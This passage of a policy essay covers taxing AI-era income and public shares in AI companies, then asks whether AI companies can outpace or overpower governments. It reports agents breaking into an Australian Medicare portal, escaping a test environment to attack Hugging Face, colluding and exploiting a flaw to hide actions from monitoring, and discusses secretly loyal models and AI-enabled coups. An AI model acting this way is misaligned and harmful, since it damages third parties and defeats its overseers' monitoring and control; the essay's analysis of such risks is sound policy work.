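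Suppose an economy produces 100 a year. Workers receive 60 and pay 30 percent of it in tax, while owners of capital receive 40 and pay 15 percent. The government collects 18 from workers and 6 from owners, or 24 in all. That is close to the US figure of about 25 percent of output, which *Public finance in the age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) uses for its estimates.

AI then takes over work until wages are 20 and capital income is 80, with output unchanged. The government now collects 6 from workers and 12 from owners, so revenue falls by a quarter, to 18. It could get back to 24 by raising the tax on capital income to 22.5 percent. Or it could leave the rates alone and wait for output to grow by a third, since it now collects 18 percent of output.

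Neither remedy looks drastic, and the new tax on capital would still be lower than the tax on wages. Raising taxes on the remaining wages would not work, because even a 100 percent rate would bring in only 20, and people would stop working long before that. Korinek and Lockwood derive the most that a tax on labor can raise as a share of output:

maximum = *s* / (1 + *εs*)

Here *s* is labor's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly people's willingness to work responds to take-home pay. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output when labor's share is 60 percent and 18 percent when it is 20 percent. Reaching that 18 percent would take a 91 percent tax on wages. The maximum approaches zero as labor's share does, so a government in this position has to tax something other than work.

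### Mobile profits, losses and growth

The example assumes that capital income stays where the government can tax it. But a company can move its profits on paper, for instance by giving the rights to its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and paying that subsidiary to use them. *The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman) estimates that in 2015, multinationals shifted 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens. If owners in the example move a quarter of their 80 abroad, revenue falls to 15, and the government needs a 30 percent tax on the remaining 60 to get back to 24. The higher rate gives owners a stronger reason to move the rest.

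Governments also undercut one another's tax rates to attract companies. The average corporate tax rate in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from about 32 percent in 2000 to roughly 24 percent in the early 2020s. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum rate of 15 percent. In January 2026, however, they agreed to exempt American multinationals from the rules that let other countries top up the tax on profits booked elsewhere. Most frontier AI companies are American, so the agreement is weakest for profits from AI.

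Some of these companies have no profits to tax yet. OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Elon Musk's xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on $3.2 billion of revenue, while Anthropic was on course for its first profitable quarter. Past losses also reduce later taxes, because US law lets a company use them to offset up to 80 percent of a year's taxable income. A company with $44 billion of past losses that then earned $50 billion in a year would pay the 21 percent federal tax on only $10 billion, or $2.1 billion instead of $10.5 billion. Its shareholders might have become very rich in the meantime, but the United States generally doesn't tax gains on shares until the owner sells them.

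Economic growth helps the government. Korinek and Lockwood note that labor earnings could even rise in absolute terms while falling as a share of output. If AI doubles output in the example, the original tax rates bring in 36 instead of 24, but wages fall to 40 and workers' take-home pay falls from 42 to 28. A government that made up the difference would spend 14 and have 22 left for everything else, slightly less than before AI. Public services might cost less by then because AI does much of the work, so this government could well be better off, but one whose economy grew by only a third would not be.

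### Taxes on profits, consumption and compute

Economists separate a company's normal return, the minimum profit that makes an investment worthwhile, from any profit above it, which they call a rent. Taxing the normal return discourages investment, but a government can tax rents heavily without changing what companies build. Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent and still has an oil industry, partly because oil fields can't be moved. Korinek and Lockwood expect AI to create large rents through market concentration, but they warn that high profits may be compensation for risk. AI companies could also move their models to another country more easily. The AI industry's closest equivalent to an oil field is probably suitable land with a large grid connection, since it can't be moved either.

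Korinek and Lockwood think consumption taxes should become the main source of revenue as wages shrink, because consumers are harder to relocate than profits. They calculate that a 37.5 percent tax on consumption could replace all current US taxes, since Americans consume about two-thirds of national income. This system could include a tax on the tokens (small units of text) that a model produces, if businesses were exempt. Taxes on compute or robots fall on investment instead, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly leave them for later.

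Korinek and Lockwood consider a time when a few owners who already have all they want, or the AI systems themselves, reinvest nearly everything that AI earns. If consumption falls to a third of output, the tax rate on it has to double to 75 percent to raise the same revenue. In that situation they suggest taxing AI capital directly, and they compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4 percent. For example, if AI capital grows from 1,000 to 1,200 in a year, a 4 percent tax takes 48 and leaves 1,152. With different assumptions about how people value future consumption, the best rate rises to about 11 percent.

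The model assumes that the government can collect the tax, but an AI industry that produced nearly everything might be able to refuse to pay it. The model is therefore a good guide to what a government should do if it keeps its power, but it isn't evidence that the government will keep it.

The instruments also differ in how much control they bring.

| Instrument | What it reaches | When it pays | Control it brings |
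|---|---|---|---|
| Profits tax | Profits that companies report in the country | After past losses run out | Little beyond access to accounts |
| Consumption tax | Residents' spending, including on foreign AI | At each purchase | Little over developers |
| Compute tax | Chips or their use | At once, even if the company loses money | Records of who has chips, and a way to slow their spread |
| Windfall commitment | Profits above a very high threshold | Possibly never | Whatever the contract grants |
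| Non-voting shares | Part of a company's value | When the company pays dividends or the government sells | None directly |
| Voting shares | Part of a company's value | When the company pays dividends or the government sells | A say over directors and major decisions |

Governments have changed their tax systems this much before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points to the modern income tax and the value-added tax as responses to major economic shifts, though he says some came late. The US Supreme Court struck down a federal income tax in 1895, and the country did not amend the Constitution to allow one until 1913. An eighteen-year delay would be far too long if an intelligence explosion moved most income from workers to owners within a few years.

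### Windfall commitments

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reach a substantial share of world output. In one illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and 20 percent on the next band. If world output were $100 trillion, a company earning $2 trillion would owe $209 billion. Signing has a low expected cost because such profits are unlikely, and it might earn the company goodwill with the public and its own staff.

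OpenAI tried something similar. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in October 2025, before any returns had exceeded it, when it restructured to raise money more easily. The nonprofit received about a quarter of the shares. What the public got in place of the cap depended partly on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have challenged the restructuring in court and used that power to obtain commitments on safety and on the nonprofit's control. A windfall contract would need the same kind of enforcement, against a company that by then might be earning more than most governments collect.

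### Public shares in AI companies

Shares can gain value years before a company makes a profit, so a government that owns them can benefit sooner than it would from a profits tax. Korinek and Lockwood also see the shares as insurance. If AI stalls, the shares return little, but the government can still tax wages. If AI replaces most work, the shares should rise in value as revenue from taxing wages collapses.

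OpenAI proposed a version of this in April 2026. Its policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* called for a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and pay the returns to every citizen. The Decoder notes that the paper leaves the financing for policymakers and AI companies to work out. The paper also supports higher taxes on top earners' capital gains and taxes related to automated labor. OpenAI describes these ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" on its page for the paper.

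In July the *Financial Times* reported a more concrete offer. OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares for no cash, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* says that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American developer to give the same share to a fund modeled on Alaska's. The talks were very preliminary, and SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* says that creating the fund would probably require an act of Congress. In June, Anthropic was reportedly not discussing a stake of its own, according to Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*. On October 1, Stan's *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Trump, when asked about stakes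 in both companies, answered "I might". He ruled out nationalizing them in the same interview, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, about what the federal government collects in three days. Divided among all Americans, that would be a one-time payment of roughly $125 each. Because OpenAI proposed the gift, accepting it would be little evidence of how much power the government has over the company.

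Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times as much, and wants it to be compulsory. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI, including data centers and advanced robotics, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a list supplied by Congress, would vote the shares and could block decisions they considered harmful. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, estimates the fund's initial value from current valuations and promises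 a 5 percent yearly dividend, or more than $1,000 per person.

That dividend would be about $350 billion a year, a fifth of what US payroll taxes bring in. At the same rate, the fund would need about $35 trillion to replace payroll taxes entirely. Companies that lose money or reinvest everything don't pay dividends, so the commission might have to sell shares to pay citizens. If it sold 5 percent of its holding every year, its half of each company would shrink to a quarter in about 14 years, and the public would lose control just as AI took over more of the economy.

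Critics quoted by The Center Square said the bill would drive AI companies offshore. Companies can't easily escape a surprise tax on existing shares by moving afterwards, but founders could start their next company elsewhere, and investors would wonder whether the tax would be repeated. The companies would also argue in court that taking half their shares is an expropriation that requires compensation. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, thought the bill unlikely to pass under Republican control. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump could still veto it.

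### What the Intel stake gave the government

The Trump administration has already bought stakes in many companies without asking Congress. By late November 2026 it held stakes in 41, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The government paid $8.9 billion in August 2025 for the largest stake, about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. That stake was worth as much as $61 billion before a fall in Intel's share price cut its value to roughly $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

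The Intel stake has been a very good investment so far, but it came with no board seats. The government has more formal control over U.S. Steel, where its "golden share" lets it veto some decisions, such as plant closures. So the size of a stake is a poor guide to the control it brings. Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign a few days before the two men agreed on the deal, which suggests that the government got the shares because it already had power over the company.

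Nvidia is a clearer example. CBS News reports that the White House was instrumental in getting Jensen Huang reinstated as chief executive in November, and the government owned none of the company's shares. In 2009 the Obama administration pushed out the head of General Motors months before the government became its majority owner, because the company needed federal money to survive. An AI company with large losses could become equally dependent on federal money if private investors stopped funding it, though they are still willing to do so.

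### When the regulator is also a shareholder

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that if the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit a model's release. The *Financial Times* report came within a week of OpenAI's announcement that it was limiting the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* argues that a stake would shield the company from regulation and make the government more inclined to rescue it with public money.

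A small stake adds less to this conflict than it seems, because the 21 percent corporate tax already gives the government an interest in every company's future profits. Owning 5 percent of the shares would raise that interest by only about a fifth, while owning half would nearly triple it. But officials rarely think about the tax a delayed model might have produced in ten years, whereas a delay would lower the share price the same day, and millions of people who receive a dividend would notice. The conflict would therefore be much worse under Sanders's plan than under OpenAI's, although his commissioners would also have votes they could use to slow a company down.

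The government already has this conflict over chips. Under the January 2026 rule on exports to China, it takes part of the proceeds from sales its officials approve, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. So the Treasury loses revenue whenever they refuse a sale on security grounds.

In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) proposes keeping the shares in a separate fund, away from any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund would have limited voting rights or none, and the company would get no special treatment from courts, regulators or purchasing officials. Norway does something similar with Equinor. The state owns two-thirds of the oil company, and a separate agency oversees its safety. The United States has no such fund for its current holdings, and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, quoted by Leddy, says a president can't create one by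 executive order.

These safeguards protect the regulator by giving up the government's control as a shareholder. The government would receive income from AI companies but would still have to steer them by law. That is probably the better arrangement while its laws remain effective. Shareholder votes would be more useful if companies began to do most of their important work internally, where regulators see little of it, because the directors whom shareholders elect can demand information that regulators may not know to ask for.

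### Countries without frontier companies

A country with no frontier AI company can't take shares from such a company or tax the profits the company earns in its home country, but it can still tax what its own residents buy. The European Union already requires foreign sellers of digital services to charge value-added tax, and it could collect the tax on AI subscriptions in the same way.

The larger problem with a consumption tax is that a country's residents may have little to spend. Suppose foreign AI companies take home 40 percent of the income from a country's output, leaving residents with 60 percent. If residents spend two-thirds of their income, a 37.5 percent consumption tax raises 15 percent of output, compared with 25 percent if they had received all the income. The government could try to tax the foreign companies' local sales directly, but that invites retaliation. Canada gave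 up its digital services tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Such a country could also buy shares in AI companies. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, and Kalash describes how Gulf states are investing their sovereign wealth in AI. India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a domestic developer, in return for public support. Owning shares abroad would bring in money but little control, and the company's home government could freeze the holding in a dispute. Poor countries have little to invest and would have to rely on gifts, but both Sanders's dividend and OpenAI's fund would pay only Americans. *The Windfall Clause* proposed a commitment meant to benefit people everywhere, but no frontier company has signed one.

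## Whether AI companies can outpace or overpower governments

Recalls, seizures and taxes work only if a government acts in time and the company has to comply. A company outpaces a government if the outcome is settled before officials act, and overpowers it if they act and fail. Suppose a company trains a dangerous model, and officials learn of it a week after the model has copied itself abroad. The company has outpaced them, even though a phone call might have stopped the training earlier. If officials had called in time but the company kept training, and neither courts nor police could stop it, the company would have overpowered them.

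A slow government needs earlier information and powers it can use quickly, but these won't help a weak government, which may already have them.

### Why governments might be too slow

The argument that companies will outpace governments has four premises. Companies are the first to learn what their models can do, because they build and test them. Legislatures take years to pass laws. Officials lack the expertise to judge what companies tell them. Government agencies adopt AI late, so they keep working at human speed while companies accelerate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this mismatch "asymmetric acceleration", and compares it to living through the technological change of the past century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

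These delays matter only if they add up to more time than there is. A government is too slow if

*k* + *d* + *e* > *s*

where *k* is the time until officials learn of a development, *d* is the time they take to decide, *e* is the time they need to carry out the decision, and *s* is the time until nobody can reverse the outcome. Slow lawmaking lengthens *d*, and secrecy lengthens *k*.

### Laws, model releases and emergency orders

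The European Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021, but could not enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2, 2026, more than five years later. The original proposal had no rules for such models. Legislators wrote most of them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about three years and eight months before enforcement could begin.

The leading AI model changes much more often than laws do. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote between two anonymous answers, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for most of a year until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in March 2024. Over the next twelve months the lead moved between companies at least five times, about once every two to three months. At that rate it would change 20 to 30 times while a law like the AI Act went from proposal to enforcement. A law can stay current through these changes because it needn't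 name the leading model. The bigger danger is that a new kind of system appears while legislators are still writing rules for the old kind, as ChatGPT did.

Congress has moved slowly on AI. House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena. Rivalry between committees may slow the next Congress too. Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. States can move more quickly. Tam's *United States* dates California's law on frontier developers to January 2026, less than a year after a state senator introduced the bill. The law requires those developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

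A government's executive branch can act within days or hours if it has some legal authority to start from. About an hour after the first plane hit the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land. In March 1933, two days after taking office, President Franklin Roosevelt closed all the country's banks under a First World War statute on trading with the enemy. Congress confirmed his power three days later, on the same day it received the bill. Similarly, Commerce stretched an export law to issue the Fable 5 directive, and Anthropic shut the models down within five hours.

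| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | 5 years 3 months |
| California's law on frontier developers, from introduction to effect | Just under a year |
| Typical time between changes of the leading company, 2024–2025 | 2 to 3 months |
| Fable 5, from launch to shutdown | 3 days |
| US banks, from Roosevelt's inauguration to their closure | 2 days |
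| US airspace, from the first crash to the order to land | About 1 hour |

Emergency orders would therefore be fast enough even if AI progress became ten times as fast and the lead changed about once a week. But the emergencies of 1933 and 2001 were obvious to officials, because depositors were lining up outside banks and the attacks were on television. Haste also leads to worse decisions. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile negotiations, believed that the government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had only 24 hours to decide.

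Emergency orders are also much better at stopping things than at building them. Roosevelt could close the banks in a day, but Congress had to pass another act to create federal deposit insurance. A president might similarly block a model overnight but need years to set up a system for deciding which models companies should build.

### The Medicare portal and Hugging Face

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI was training and testing an internal model without the safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research spending on medicines for skin conditions. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent found a way to run commands on the service, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones.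 OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10 it emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at the agency responsible saw the email the next afternoon, confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on September 19.

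News of the break-in took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. The documents give no sign that anyone at OpenAI noticed the break-in during the first 54. OpenAI then knew for 29 days without telling the government, and the news took another nine days to move through the government. The company learned before the government did, as the argument predicts, but its own agent had outpaced it too. A rule requiring companies to report incidents immediately would have eliminated only the 29-day delay, and catching the break-in sooner would have required better monitoring inside OpenAI.

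The first report was also unreliable. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords, and officials repeated this to their minister on September 18. According to IT-Online, OpenAI later said publicly that credentials were among the things the model retrieved.

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in because it was reviewing old runs after a much larger incident. Between July 11 and 13, agents in one of its hacking tests escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages, and that about 700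 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups have not checked the patches.

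Australia's government could still influence the outcome. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". The government set up a task force that will consider whether OpenAI broke the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Sam Altman declined to appear at a parliamentary hearing on October 6, but his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to apologize and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

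OpenAI took 83 days to notify Australia, about as long as a company typically kept the lead in 2024 and 2025. A more important development, such as AI systems beginning to build their own successors, could have gone unreported for just as long, and officials might then have been assessing a model the company had already replaced.

### Expertise and the government's own use of AI

The leading labs understand their technology better than regulators do, as Segal points out, so a breakthrough could catch governments unprepared. The US government has capable testers, but they can test only the models they receive. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has said officials won't "sit around and wait" for companies to report on their own work. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that the Force is considering outside audits whose results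 officials could verify.

Governments could also use AI to keep up. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, argued that the US federal government was falling behind the private sector in adopting AI, and that a growing gap would leave it unable to respond to the most serious dangers from AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) later found that adoption had accelerated, but that a handful of large agencies accounted for most of it. Gallup also later found that federal and state workers had taken up AI tools rapidly over two years, though the public sector still trailed the leading private industries.

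How much officials use AI on average is a poor measure of whether a government can respond to a frontier company. An intelligence agency that can test a new model in a day matters more than thousands of officials who draft letters with a chatbot. AI would have removed only part of the delay in Canberra. Software could have read OpenAI's email within seconds instead of a day and a half, but confirming the flaw and passing the news up through the government took most of the nine days. In *Bureaucracy and the Future of Global AI Competition*, McBride (2025) argues that states will gain most from AI if they also change their internal processes and staffing, and he thinks the United States has no clear vision for doing so.

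A government that is slow to adopt AI may later rush to adopt it after a crisis. It would then have little time to compare suppliers or test their systems, so it might become faster by becoming dependent on whichever company was ready to help.

### The argument that institutions have time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will change society slowly enough for institutions to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organizations to change how they work. The last step is slow even when the first is fast. Factories needed about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because they had to redesign their buildings and production around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but by one estimate they used it for no more than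 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, partly because regulators require it to be. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the transformation to take decades, and they would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict AI drastically in advance.

Some evidence from 2026 supports them. Brookings found the uneven adoption they would expect, and the Medicare incident did little damage. Australia also responded in the way they recommend when the minister asked for the statistics to be moved from the old portal to a better-protected government platform.

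But slow adoption doesn't protect against a model that causes harm before anyone adopts it. The Medicare agent was an internal model that OpenAI never intended to release, and no Australian agency had chosen to use it. AI research is another exception, because the company that builds a model is also its first user and doesn't have to persuade a customer to reorganize. By Anthropic's own figures, the share of the company's research completed by AI rose from almost none to about a quarter within months, far faster than electricity spread through factories.

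Those figures don't show that research has sped up by a similar amount. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much such automation would accelerate AI capabilities. If the acceleration is small, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about how much time governments have. If it is large, tax offices and labor ministries may have years to adapt while the officials responsible for frontier companies have months.

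Fist and colleagues want the government to decide in advance how much automation of AI research would be dangerous. A company that crossed that threshold would then have incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This shortens *d* in the inequality, because officials would already have made the hardest decision. It doesn't change *k* unless companies also have to disclose how much of their research AI is doing, which is why Fist and colleagues also recommend greater transparency.

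### Corporate sovereignty and dependence on suppliers

A well-informed government could still fail if companies didn't have to obey it. The political analyst Ian Bremmer, whom Segal quotes, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that technology companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space, beyond the reach of regulators. They write and enforce the rules there. In January 2021, for example, Facebook and Twitter suspended the sitting US president's accounts. Segal adds that AI companies could set safety standards that constrain later regulation, or cut a weaker state off from models and compute during a tax dispute.

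Companies do have power over digital space, but they exercise it through staff, servers and bank accounts inside some state's territory. A government that can reach a company's people or money can overrule it if it objects strongly enough. In 2021 Russia got Apple and Google to remove an opposition voting app after threatening to prosecute their local employees. In August 2024 a Brazilian Supreme Court justice blocked Elon Musk's social network X for defying court orders and froze the accounts of his satellite company Starlink. X paid its fines, complied with the orders and was back online after about 40 days. Neither Russia nor Brazil was the home country of the companies involved.

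A company could get further by becoming indispensable, because it would then not need force. It could refuse a government's order, and officials would have to consider what punishing it would do to hospitals or air defenses. The Pentagon could risk its dispute with Anthropic partly because OpenAI was ready to replace it. A company could use dependence to overpower a government only if it led by a wide margin, the government had no acceptable rival or open-weight model to turn to, and the company could withdraw its service. Anthropic couldn't shut down the models it had delivered to the Pentagon. A government that insists on similar terms can keep using its models during a dispute, though they will become outdated.

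*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This costs more, and officials would have to test that each system could take over from the others.

### Spending on elections

Companies can also try to influence who holds office. Leading the Future, which favors light federal regulation of AI, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Public First Action, which wants stricter oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

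NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that at least 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won in November, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. This is weaker evidence of Leading the Future's influence than it looks, because many of its candidates had safe seats and would have won anyway. The two groups opposed each other directly in a Democratic primary in New York, where Public First spent $15 million to support Alex Bores, the author of the state's AI law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost despite Public First's higher spending. Neither group's donors can have wanted the public to think AI would do society more harm than good, but by Election Day two-thirds of voters did.

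The spending may have more effect on which policies candidates are willing to support. Both groups promote AI, though they disagree about how to regulate it, so a candidate who wanted to stop frontier development could expect little help from either. But AI companies are divided, and they are not the largest donors. Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, and the cryptocurrency industry's main group spent $166 million.

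### Decisive strategic advantage

An intelligence explosion could make a company's lead much more valuable. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival when AI research becomes ten times as fast. If the rival stays six months behind, the gap will equal five years of progress at today's rate.

A project with a large enough lead might have a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) suggests that the first project to develop superintelligence might quickly automate more than 99 percent of the economy, build an army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and sabotage its competitors. The project would then be a de facto world government. Forethought calls this speculative and the note a work in progress. It thinks the outcome depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, and how much the project can do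 without outside suppliers.

| Step | What a company needs | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over its research | Enough chips and electricity for a vast number of AI researchers | The government limits either one, or further progress becomes too difficult |
| Its lead becomes decisive | Months of rapid progress that rivals can't match | A rival is close behind or steals the weights |
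| Its leaders control the AI | Systems that obey them over the law and the company's board | The systems don't obey, or employees refuse to help |
| It turns capability into force | Weapons and factories, or control of the state's own systems | Suppliers or inspectors notice, and the army acts first |
| Nobody intervenes in time | Secrecy, or a government that can't decide | An employee, an auditor or a foreign government raises the alarm |

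Forethought considers a private company less likely to succeed than a government project or an international one, because the company's own government starts with far greater military power, can monitor the company, and can take it over once the danger is clear. The military advantage is hard to dispute, but the government's ability to monitor the company is more doubtful, given that OpenAI apparently took weeks to notice what its own agent had done in Australia.

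*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three ways to seize power with AI. Plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks on his power. Building a private army would be very hard to hide because it takes factories, metals and land. The existing army could also destroy the factories before they had produced much. This could change if a company's technology let it build weapons within days, but the company would be vulnerable until then.

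A company trying to overpower a government would probably do better to control the AI in the state's army than to build its own army. Davidson and colleagues warn of secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve its users but actually serves someone else, and is hard to catch. Running the model on government computers would not prevent this, because the company would build in the loyalty before delivery. The plot would work only if a few people could tamper with training without their colleagues noticing, official tests missed the tampering, and the armed forces relied on the compromised model. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend audits for secret loyalties. Buying from several suppliers would also protect the rest of the armed forces if one model were compromised.

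Employees are also a safeguard. *AI-enabled coups* notes that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants. A chief executive similarly relies on engineers, who might refuse an order or report it. This safeguard weakens as AI does more of the engineers' work. The company would still need chips and electricity, which a government could cut off unless it too had come to depend on the same data centers. A government therefore has the best chance of stopping a company early on, but that is also when it has the least evidence that it should.

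### The companies' own pauses and requests

In September 2026 an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and in some cases reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, so the public didn't know about it for three weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic had also each paused some riskier training over the summer.

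The pauses show that frontier companies can stop quickly, which weakens any claim that a government order to do so would be impractical. Neither account of the September pause mentions an official ordering it or approving its end, which suggests that the company made both decisions. Governments may have influenced it indirectly, since Australia's anger and other inquiries had made another incident potentially more damaging. But a company that stops for 11 days to repair its security might not stop for six months while a rival catches up.

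The Trump administration could have asked for more and chose not to. Kupor argued against a broad slowdown because other countries would continue, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called warnings of existential risk alarmist and urged the industry to police itself, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*. Companies have not outpaced a government that knows about a problem and decides to leave it to them. The government's decision still affects the outcome, though it may later lose the ability to choose differently.

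Some AI companies have been asking for regulation. On December 1, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei had again asked the federal government to impose his proposed rules on all frontier companies, and that the proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Such requests suggest that companies need governments to constrain their rivals. Each may be willing to slow down if the others do, but none can force them to. A company that expected to overpower the government soon would also have little reason to spend tens of millions of dollars on elections.

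A company can also propose regulation that limits the government's power over it. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress in the fall, and that its leak put the company on the defensive. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would place substantial duties on the largest developers, including risk tests, public reports on new models and regular reviews by outside evaluators. But the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable disaster in the near future that would cost over $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal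 judge in Washington to order it.

The Fable 5 directive was based on a bypass that produced an exploit older models could also write, and that evidence would probably not have met that standard. After June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. The draft would also give officials better information by requiring outside evaluators to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours, but Commerce could no longer shut a model down the same evening with a letter.

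## Which governments keep leverage

When Anthropic shut down Fable 5 in June, users in every country lost it because of a letter from the US government. The model would have gone offline even if ministers in Kenya or Portugal had wanted it to stay online. By the counterfactual test, only the United States was decisive that evening. The claim that governments can stop AI companies may therefore be true of one or two states but few others.

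### The United States and China

The US government has the strongest position because most frontier companies have their staff and head offices on its territory. It has blocked one model and influenced when another was released and to whom. It also has the best chance of keeping power, since it can get access to the companies' model weights and many of the largest data centers, and it commands the strongest military. But it will keep that power only if its officials can still check what AI systems are doing once those systems run its agencies.

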